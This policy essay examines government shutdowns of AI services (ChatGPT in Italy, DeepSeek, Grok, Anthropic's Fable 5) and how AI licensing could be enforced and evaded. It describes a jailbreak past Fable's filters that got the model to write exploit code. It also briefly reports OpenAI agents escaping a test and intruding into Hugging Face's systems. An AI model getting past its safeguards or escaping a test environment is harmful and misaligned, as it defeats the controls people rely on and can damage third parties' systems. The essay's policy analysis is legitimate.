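On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used its power under the General Data Protection Regulation to order OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, produced false statements about people, and did not check users' ages.

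The order covered data, but ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI therefore blocked visitors from Italy and refunded its Italian subscribers.

In April the Garante published its conditions for ChatGPT's return, with a deadline for each. By the end of the month OpenAI had to explain its use of data, rely on a proper legal basis, ask Italian users their age, and let people object to the use of their data for training and have false information corrected or erased. It had until September to add real age checks. ChatGPT came back on April 28 with new notices, an objection form and a button for users to confirm their age. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements, so it offered to erase them.

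The evidence on harm to users is mixed. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first compared about 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while more people looked for ways around the block. Their later study of more than 36,000 programmers found that experienced ones did worse on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Both studies probably understate the effect of a complete shutdown, since some of the programmers will have evaded Italy's block.

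### DeepSeek and Grok

The Garante used the same power against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. It had asked the companies behind DeepSeek what data the chatbot collected and where the data were stored. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days after asking, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. An order has much less influence on a company that denies the regulator's authority than it had on OpenAI, which negotiated because it wanted to keep doing business in Europe.

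South Korea's privacy commission achieved more with a milder measure. In February 2025, it urged DeepSeek to stop new downloads of its app, and DeepSeek did. Existing users could keep the app, and the website stayed open. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without the users' consent. Downloads resumed in April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

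In January 2026, communications regulators in Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualized images of real women and children. Malaysia's regulator had already sent two notices, and it thought the company's replies relied too much on users to report abuse. The company first limited image generation on its social network X to paying subscribers, who could still make such images. It then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23. Indonesia lifted its own on February 1 and warned that it could block Grok again.

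Both countries' blocks also cut off Grok's text answers, although the danger came from images. British and European Union regulators opened investigations but left Grok running. Since all this pressure came in the same few weeks, it is hard to tell how much the two blocks contributed to xAI's changes.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

The largest stoppage so far took place in the United States, under an administration that had promised not to license AI. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked officials to design a voluntary system for examining frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

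A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave Mythos to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems, and released Fable to the public with filters that sent risky requests to a weaker model.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next. On the evening of June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's filters. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then gave it 90 minutes to do so. Early that evening the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States.

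Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone, though its older models stayed available. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) suggests that the company had a strong reason not to let foreign users through by mistake.

David Sacks gave the administration's reasons on social media the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". He described the danger as equivalent to that of a working cyberweapon. An unnamed source close to the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

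Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall.

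Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If so, the shutdown took little away from attackers. Officials could reply that a bypass found within two days of release suggested worse ones to come. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

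Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had based the order on its own assessment of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he credited this kind of work to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers at that center consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. A strong safeguard can still be inadequate for a very dangerous model, but the government would have needed to explain why this one was inadequate.

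### How access came back

On June 26 the department let selected American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests, so the service was slightly worse for some users when it returned. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. These promises went well beyond fixing the fault, but a company whose main product is offline would find it hard to refuse such terms.

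### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license to export something. Kessler told Congress that, unlike export licenses, such letters don't need formal sign-off from other departments.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two grounds given in the letter. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other was a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

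It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. For years the department had treated using software over the internet as outside export controls. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

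Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible three days after the order, before Bloomberg had published the letter. One theory he considered was that the law might cover dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. That theory is harder to use because the letter restricted the models as a whole rather than particular answers.

No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a California company that builds software for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23 because its programmers in Canada had lost access to the models. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) explains that the company dropped the case after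 access returned. The government could therefore use the same untested legal theory again.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch.

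OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objects to making such a process the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Government experts tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9. Sam Altman mentioned "many changes" during this period but did not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the 13-day delay made the model safer.

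The two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI had needed permission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source said the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and that a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The executive order did not require permission. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two models, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. The result resembled Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, except that no public rule specified what would cause the government to move from a request to a sanction.

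The White House finished its voluntary framework at the start of August and declined to publish it. The public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, where the thresholds lay or who counted as a "trusted partner" with early access (Fortune, 2026). Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and officials can classify the process for making that decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that other firms would stay out because they knew too little about the framework.

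### Licensing without law

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a license. Without a statute, the administration decided what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. The think tank leans Democratic, but its description fits what happened to Fable, which needed an actual license. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI could legally have refused, though the risk of doing so is unknown.

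One lesson critics take from the episode is that discretion over deployment invites abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, holding back a model that competes with one his family has invested in, or secretly demanding political changes to a model's answers. An administration could do any of these through an unpublished framework.

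There were reasons to suspect bias against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk and was already in court with it over that decision, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. An official told Axios that no other model posed the same threat because none matched Mythos. Mythos's full abilities may be unmatched, but the jailbreak at issue demonstrated something weaker models could also do.

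Other facts suggest the administration was not acting out of revenge. It restricted OpenAI's model too, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks. The Center for American Progress itself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The episode shows more clearly that secrecy makes it impossible to rule out abuse than that abuse took place.

The proposed safeguards for shutoff orders are written grounds, publication and court review. The Center for American Progress would also let Congress override an order. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, asks the administration to work with Congress on a public framework in law, and Anthropic also wanted a process set by statute. Italy shows that publication is practical, since anyone could read the Garante's conditions and see which of them OpenAI had met.

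A government can't publish a working jailbreak, but it can publish the legal basis for a shutdown, a summary of the danger and what the company must do to restore service. It can show the rest to the company and a judge in private. Anthropic had to repair the fault, but it started with less written evidence than this would provide.

Court review helps only if it is fast enough. Legion's case ended before a court ruled. The House bills on shutdown powers would set deadlines for some challenges. Congress could also let a judge rule on an order after it has expired, so that officials learn the limits of their power before they use it again.

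These safeguards matter just as much under a licensing law. A license with measurable conditions would leave less room for favoritism than the June letter did, but vague criteria like those in New York's bill could make favoritism routine.

### What users lose

Governments have been more willing to stop popular AI services than the theory of the unusable top penalty suggests. But the services were easier to do without than a nursing home, as their age and the alternatives show:

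| Service | How long the public had had it | Length of the stoppage | What users still had |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Four months | Four weeks | Other chatbots |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | About a month, as a popular app | Ten weeks, for new downloads only | The website, and apps already installed |
| Grok in Malaysia | About a year, as a free service | 12 days | Other chatbots |
| Fable 5 worldwide | Three days | 19 days | Anthropic's older models and its competitors' |

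The Fable case shows that the US government can take a new model away from its users at a few hours' notice. It does not show whether the government would do the same to a system that hospitals had used for five years, since hardly anyone can have come to depend on Fable in three days. The list also leaves out cases in which regulators considered an order but were afraid to issue it, because they rarely announce that.

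Even so, the June order hurt people with no connection to the danger. Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to their own company's models, and so did Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing them for safety.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a business may have a model built into its sales software, programming tools or automated agents, sometimes set to update automatically to the newest version. Before switching to another model, the business may have to check it against promises to customers, data rules and its own testing requirements. A bank that needed six weeks for those checks would spend longer switching than Fable spent offline.

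Dependence also affects who gets relief. Critical infrastructure operators regained access to Mythos on June 26, which made sense because a power company without defensive tools endangers the public. But a small business whose income depends on a model has little chance of such an exemption. Exemptions would also remove the loudest complaints and so reduce pressure on the regulator, which means a shutdown could last longer than it should for everyone else.

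A company may benefit from being hard to replace. If regulators never suspend a service that hospitals depend on, the operator has a reason to sell to hospitals before it addresses its safety record.

### Partial restrictions and notice periods

A narrower order can protect users, but only if the operator is able to carry it out. The June 12 letter allowed American citizens to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to separate them from everyone else, so the restriction became a worldwide shutdown. A regulator could avoid this by requiring operators to show, before launch, that they can switch off a single function, country or group of customers without stopping the rest.

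For two weeks, Anthropic could have used Fable's existing filters to send every request about software security to its older model, and kept Fable available for work such as drafting contracts or summarizing reports. Anthropic's eventual repair was a more precise version of this. But officials would have had to trust the filters just after Amazon had got past them. They could reasonably have insisted on a quick outside test first, with the model offline for days instead of weeks.

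Banning Grok from editing photographs of people would have removed most of the danger while keeping the text service available. South Korea's ban on new downloads suited a careless use of data, which needed correcting but put nobody in immediate physical danger.

Notice before a shutdown gives users time to find a substitute, at the cost of leaving the fault in place. Suppose that stopping a medical chatbot overnight would injure 30 people who relied on its medicine reminders, and that ten days' notice would reduce this to five. Notice prevents 25 injuries from disruption, so it is worth giving only if the fault itself injures fewer than 2.5 people a day:

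injuries from the fault per day × days of notice < injuries from disruption that notice prevents

Overall, the notice period prevents 15 injuries if the service causes one a day, but adds 15 if it causes four a day. Notice is a particularly bad idea for a security flaw, because attackers learn how long they have left to exploit it.

A regulator can often stop the dangerous function immediately and give notice before shutting off everything else. It could also require the operator to keep an earlier approved version ready as a backup, which Anthropic's customers had by luck. The backup must not share the fault. Because running it costs money, the requirement makes most sense for services whose sudden loss could injure someone. The operator could test the backup by moving 1% of its customers to it for a day each year and recording what breaks.

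## Who would hold the license, and how sanctions could be evaded

A regulator can move a company up a sanction ladder only if it can link a new fault to an earlier warning. This is easy with doctors, who remain the same people when they change hospitals. The Larkfield example was written as if it were just as easy with a chatbot company, even though Larkfield's developer changed the model halfway through the story, and Larkfield could have switched to another developer's model or closed and reopened under a new name.

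### Licensing software that keeps changing

*AI Deployment Authorisation* defines a deployment by the model, its data, the actions the system can take, the human supervision, the shutdown controls and the intended use. Strictly speaking, a change to any of these creates a new deployment. If each license covered only one exact deployment, weekly model updates would require 52 approvals a year.

A license that names only the company has the opposite problem, because a suspension can continue after the company has replaced the faulty software. Larkfield's hearing took place 24 days after its suspension. If Larkfield had updated its software weekly, it could have argued at the hearing that the faulty version was already three versions out of date.

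A reasonable compromise is to license a company for a particular function, such as advice on common medicines, and require it to record which version of its AI system it ran on which dates. A penalty for misconduct, such as switching off an emergency filter, would stay on the company's record through every update. A restriction for a software fault would last until the current version passed the tests the old one had failed.

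The FDA requires new approval only for larger changes to medical devices, and California does the same for driverless cars. The European Union has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, but it does not apply yet. But a small update can break something unrelated, so an AI regulator would also need to run automatic tests on every version. It would have to keep changing the test questions, or developers could tune their models to pass.

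A company may switch models to fix a fault or to escape a restriction on the old model. Even if the company intends a repair, the new model may have the same fault. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which examines AI agents in financial markets, found that the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. It leaves open whether this happens in other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. A regulator should therefore test the new model for the old fault before lifting a restriction.

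Some philosophers and computer scientists think the danger of shared models is exaggerated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm for every decision makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere. Their argument is about exclusion, for example from jobs, but a faulty update would still reach every company that installed it.

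### One faulty update and 500 licensed deployers

Suppose 500 licensed medical chatbots run on the same rented model. The model's developer releases an update that gives an adult dose for a child in one of every 1,000 conversations about dosing. If each chatbot has 2,000 of these conversations a month, each deployer could find about two wrong answers a month in its logs, and there would be about 1,000 across all 500 chatbots.

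The developer could have prevented the harm most cheaply. A test of 3,000 conversations has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. If a pharmacist charges $2 to check each conversation, the test costs the developer $6,000. If all 500 deployers ran it separately, they would spend $3 million in total.

The deployers could also have prevented it by using ordinary software to check each dose against a standard table before showing it. The developer may not know that its customers give advice about children. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a similar division of knowledge when one company modifies another's model. The company modifying the model may know too little about how it was built to find the risks, and the original developer can't predict every change.

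The regulator could respond in three ways:

| | Sanction each deployer | Sanction the developer | Withdraw the faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Who loses service if the order is a suspension | Users of all 500 chatbots | Those users, and customers with unrelated products that work properly | Nobody, if a safe earlier version is available |
| Effect on prevention | Deployers add their own checks | The developer tests more before release | Little, because nobody pays a penalty |
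| Effect on reporting | Deployers have a reason to stay silent | Deployers can report safely, but the developer has a reason to hide the fault | Both can report at little cost |

An official who could finish two cases a week would need almost five years to sanction every deployer. Withdrawing the version is the best first step because it ends the danger quickly. The regulator could then fine the developer if the developer skipped its tests, and sanction any deployer that kept running the withdrawn version or lacked a dose check that its license required.

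Trucking is a working example of this approach. American truckers record their driving hours with electronic logging devices. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) reports that the federal regulator removed 121 devices from its approved list in November and required fleets to replace them. The regulator did not have to bring a case against every fleet that had bought one.

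The choice of sanction also affects whether the regulator hears about the fault. If each of the 500 deployers has a 1% chance of noticing the fault and reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99%. If fear of license sanctions cuts each deployer's chance to 0.1%, the regulator has only a 39% chance of hearing from anyone. The regulator should therefore waive penalties for deployers that promptly report a fault in a shared model. The developer needs a separate duty to report because it sees complaints from all its customers.

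Licensing only the deployers could make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents an economic model in which a developer invests in safety and a deployer then adds to it. Suppose each point of safety in the finished product brings in $4 million, split equally between the two companies, and adding *x* points costs a company *x*² million dollars. Without regulation, each company adds one point, so the product scores 2.

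If a regulator requires the deployer's product to score at least 1.8, the developer can stop investing, because the deployer must reach 1.8 anyway. The developer loses $400,000 in revenue but saves $1 million in costs, and the product is less safe than before. If the regulator also makes the developer contribute 1.2 points, the score rises to 2.2. The two companies together then earn $6.36 million instead of $6 million, so both gain from the rule with a suitable split.

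The model reduces safety to a single number and assumes regulators strictly enforce the standard, so its results don't show how large the effect would be in practice. It does reveal a weakness in bills like North Carolina's, which would put nearly all the duties on whoever operates or distributes the chatbot. Either a demanding standard for deployers or a duty on developers to test their models avoids the problem.

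### Trucking companies that came back under new names

In August 2008 a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucks and buses, had ordered the operator off the road two months earlier, but the operator had kept running under a new identity. At the time, a banned company could apply again online with the same name, address and phone number, and the agency had no process for detecting this. The industry calls companies that do this "chameleon carriers".

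GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) looked for chameleons in the agency's registration data. Proving that a company is a chameleon normally requires a legal case, so GAO searched for new applicants with two warning signs:

- The applicant's details, such as its name, address, phone number or officers, closely matched those of an earlier company.
- The earlier company had a motive to hide its past, such as a severe crash, a fine, an order to stop operating or a bankruptcy.

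GAO found 759 such applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Much of the increase came from growth in the industry, since these companies' share of all applicants rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%. Of the suspicious companies that registered from 2005 through 2010, 18% were later in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other new companies. These percentages aren't adjusted for how many trucks each company ran or how long it stayed in business, which may explain part of the difference.

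A match between a new applicant and an older company can be innocent, for example when a family re-registers a business after a death or divorce. To check for this, GAO compared older companies with and without a motive to hide, and found that those with a motive were about twice as likely to match a new applicant. If troubled companies have innocent reasons to re-register as often as other companies do, this suggests that about half of the suspicious matches were innocent. A regulator can use matches to decide whom to investigate, but a match alone can't justify refusing a license.

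After the Sherman crash, the FMCSA began vetting all new bus companies that carried passengers for hire, and later all household movers. By May 2011 it had rejected 1,408 of 5,777 applications, though some applicants had merely failed to answer its questions. Another 527 movers switched their applications to freight, which the agency did not vet. Officials suspected that some did so to avoid scrutiny. A company could similarly try to avoid a law that licensed only medical chatbots by calling its product a wellness coach.

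GAO also found that catching a chameleon is much easier before it has permission to operate, because the applicant has to supply the evidence. Afterwards the agency has to prove that the old and new companies are the same, and state laws can make this hard. In Florida the agency had to show that the same people were involved in both businesses, so an owner could get around this by naming a spouse as the new company's officer. After a 2010 ruling left it unclear whether state or federal law applied, cases that had taken one regional office three to six weeks took six to twelve months. Licensing therefore has a practical advantage over a power to stop services that are already running.

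The penalties were weak too. The minimum fine for a first evasion was $200, less than the $300 application fee. But the FMCSA told GAO that very high fines could give companies a reason to become chameleons.

The agency adopted GAO's recommendations. It trained its auditors in 2012, tested a version of GAO's method in 2013, and has vetted all new applicants since February 2016, according to GAO. But chameleons remain a problem. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) cites an estimate of several thousand suspicious registration numbers. Applicants had previously needed only an email address, a name and a physical address. FreightWaves' *Motus steps up* mentions cases of 700 registration numbers at one address.

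The new system, Motus, opened in May 2026. It requires a government ID and a face scan, and checks that the business is real. The agency also plans to verify about 800,000 existing registrants when they first log in. It is too early to tell whether this works. By September the agency was still stabilizing Motus and had stopped penalizing carriers for some overdue record updates, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reports.

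Nobody has a reliable current count of chameleon carriers. FreightCaviar's *REVOKE Act Targets Chameleon Carriers* repeats one consultant's judgment that 10% to 20% of carriers on the road may not be who they claim to be. GAO's figure was 1.7%, but it covered only new applicants. An amendment that the House Transportation Committee (2026) published in May would direct GAO to produce a new estimate.

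CCJ's *More legislation looks to address chameleon carriers* (2026) explains that federal rules require a carrier to have a registration number but don't say that the number must be active. The REVOKE Act, which two House members introduced in September, would add that requirement. It would also let the government deactivate a number immediately if a carrier has no valid registration or misses a required update. An AI licensing law should likewise state that operating on a suspended license is illegal and set a penalty for it.

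### What a new name does to deterrence

If a company's owners can start again under a new name, no sanction can cost them much more than doing so. Suppose the deployer in the earlier example, whose license is worth $100 million, could set up a new company for $2 million but would lose a tenth of its business, worth $10 million. Revocation would then cost the owners $12 million. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of revocation falls from $5 million to $600,000, which is still more than the $200,000 the company could save by skipping tests.

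A small company has much less to lose. If a start-up's license is worth $1 million and it could reopen for $20,000 with nearly all its customers, the expected cost of revocation is about $1,000. Well-known companies would probably keep their names and fight the sanction, while small ones would be more tempted to close and reopen under a new name.

A sanctioned company could also transfer a chatbot to a new company more easily than a trucking business. Roadside inspectors have caught chameleons by noticing an old company's name under fresh paint, but a chatbot's code and customer list can change hands without anyone seeing. An AI regulator could look for other matches between the two companies, such as the same owners, bank account, customers or written instructions to the model. This vetting need not be expensive. GAO estimated that the FMCSA could have vetted every suspicious freight applicant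 by adding two or three specialists to its team of six.

### People, registers and suppliers

Licensing named individuals as well as the company would make it harder to evade a sanction by starting again under a new name. The Solicitors Regulation Authority already does this with the AI law firm Garfield, whose solicitors would carry their disciplinary records to any new firm. Britain's driverless-car law will require a nominated manager once the full system is running. A sanctioned owner could still operate through a figurehead, such as the spouse in the Florida case. The rules therefore have to cover owners and anyone else who controls the business, and regulators would need investigators to prove who does.

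A shared register of sanctions would stop a company from escaping its record by moving to another state or sector. American medicine has one, the National Practitioner Data Bank. But state boards often failed to discipline doctors whom hospitals had already sanctioned, so a register helps only if regulators act on it. Employers can ignore public records too, as some do when they rehire financial advisers despite records of misconduct. For AI deployers, such a register has only been proposed.

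Model suppliers could refuse to serve a company without an active license. California already requires providers to cut off customers who remove the hidden marks from AI-generated media, but that duty doesn't cover other misconduct. Williams and colleagues expect regulators will need to make developers limit the risks from customers' modifications. They also warn that developers might become too restrictive and that regulators might be unable to step in when a developer's safeguards fail.

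Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that AI runs on, could also stop an unlicensed service. Perez proposes emergency authority to order them to do so, because several companies often share control of an AI agent, and the agent may keep running elsewhere after one of them stops it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing who was responsible. Four days later OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, which had escaped from a test. A regulator that had to identify the licensee before acting would have had to wait those four days.

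No law yet gives American regulators this kind of general power over cloud companies. The power would also be imprecise, because a cloud company can see that a customer is using its computers but usually can't judge whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound.

### Open-weight models and licensed chips

Open-weight models weaken the last two remedies. If a regulator revoked Larkfield's license and the developer of its AI model cut off access, Larkfield could download an open-weight model and run it on a rented server abroad. No developer could then cut off its access, and the server's host might ignore foreign orders.

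The regulator could still act against whatever stayed in the country, such as Larkfield's managers, bank account and business customers, so using an open-weight model doesn't put a domestic company beyond the regulator's reach. But if the owners also moved abroad and gave the chatbot away, the regulator could do little except block the website, and some users would get around the block, as programmers apparently did in Italy. When people run the model on their home computers, there is no deployer to sanction.

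Some researchers would put the license in the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which an AI chip would work only while it held a valid cryptographic license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. If the second processor did not install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, it would block the chip. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

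Manufacturers have built some of the parts, such as chips that encrypt the data they are processing, but the full system is still only a proposal. Both reports describe protection against determined attackers, including governments, as an unsolved engineering problem. Chips already in use lack the necessary parts.

Even if licensed chips worked perfectly, they would do little to restrain most deployers. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their devices could govern only the most advanced AI, while a chatbot that recommends medicine doses can run on much less computing power. A chip also can't check whether a dose is correct. A regulator could set a shorter interval, but if licenses expired every three months, a company that lost its permission could keep running its system for up to three months. Licensed chips are better suited to controlling the training of very powerful models.

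### Where a license could be enforced today

Driverless cars are the easiest case because they have license plates, police officers can see them, and California has already suspended and restricted the companies that run them.

Hospitals, banks and law firms that buy AI services usually hold licenses of their own, so a regulator could forbid them to use an unlicensed AI system and could check their records for compliance. An AI company that reopened under a new name to evade a sanction would have to satisfy each customer's lawyers and purchasing staff. A legislature could start by having existing regulators enforce AI licensing in these industries.

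A license could also work for large consumer services that charge people in the country, because they have well-known names and revenue to protect. The main doubt is whether a regulator would suspend a service that millions of people use. A regulator would be more willing to suspend small consumer apps, but their owners could more easily reopen. Identity checks and GAO's matching method would catch some of these owners, but experience in trucking suggests that many others would get through.

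Today, a regulator could not enforce a license against a free service run from abroad or a model running on someone's own computer. Strict licensing could also push people toward those alternatives, so the regulator has to weigh that risk when deciding whether to suspend a licensed service or only restrict it.
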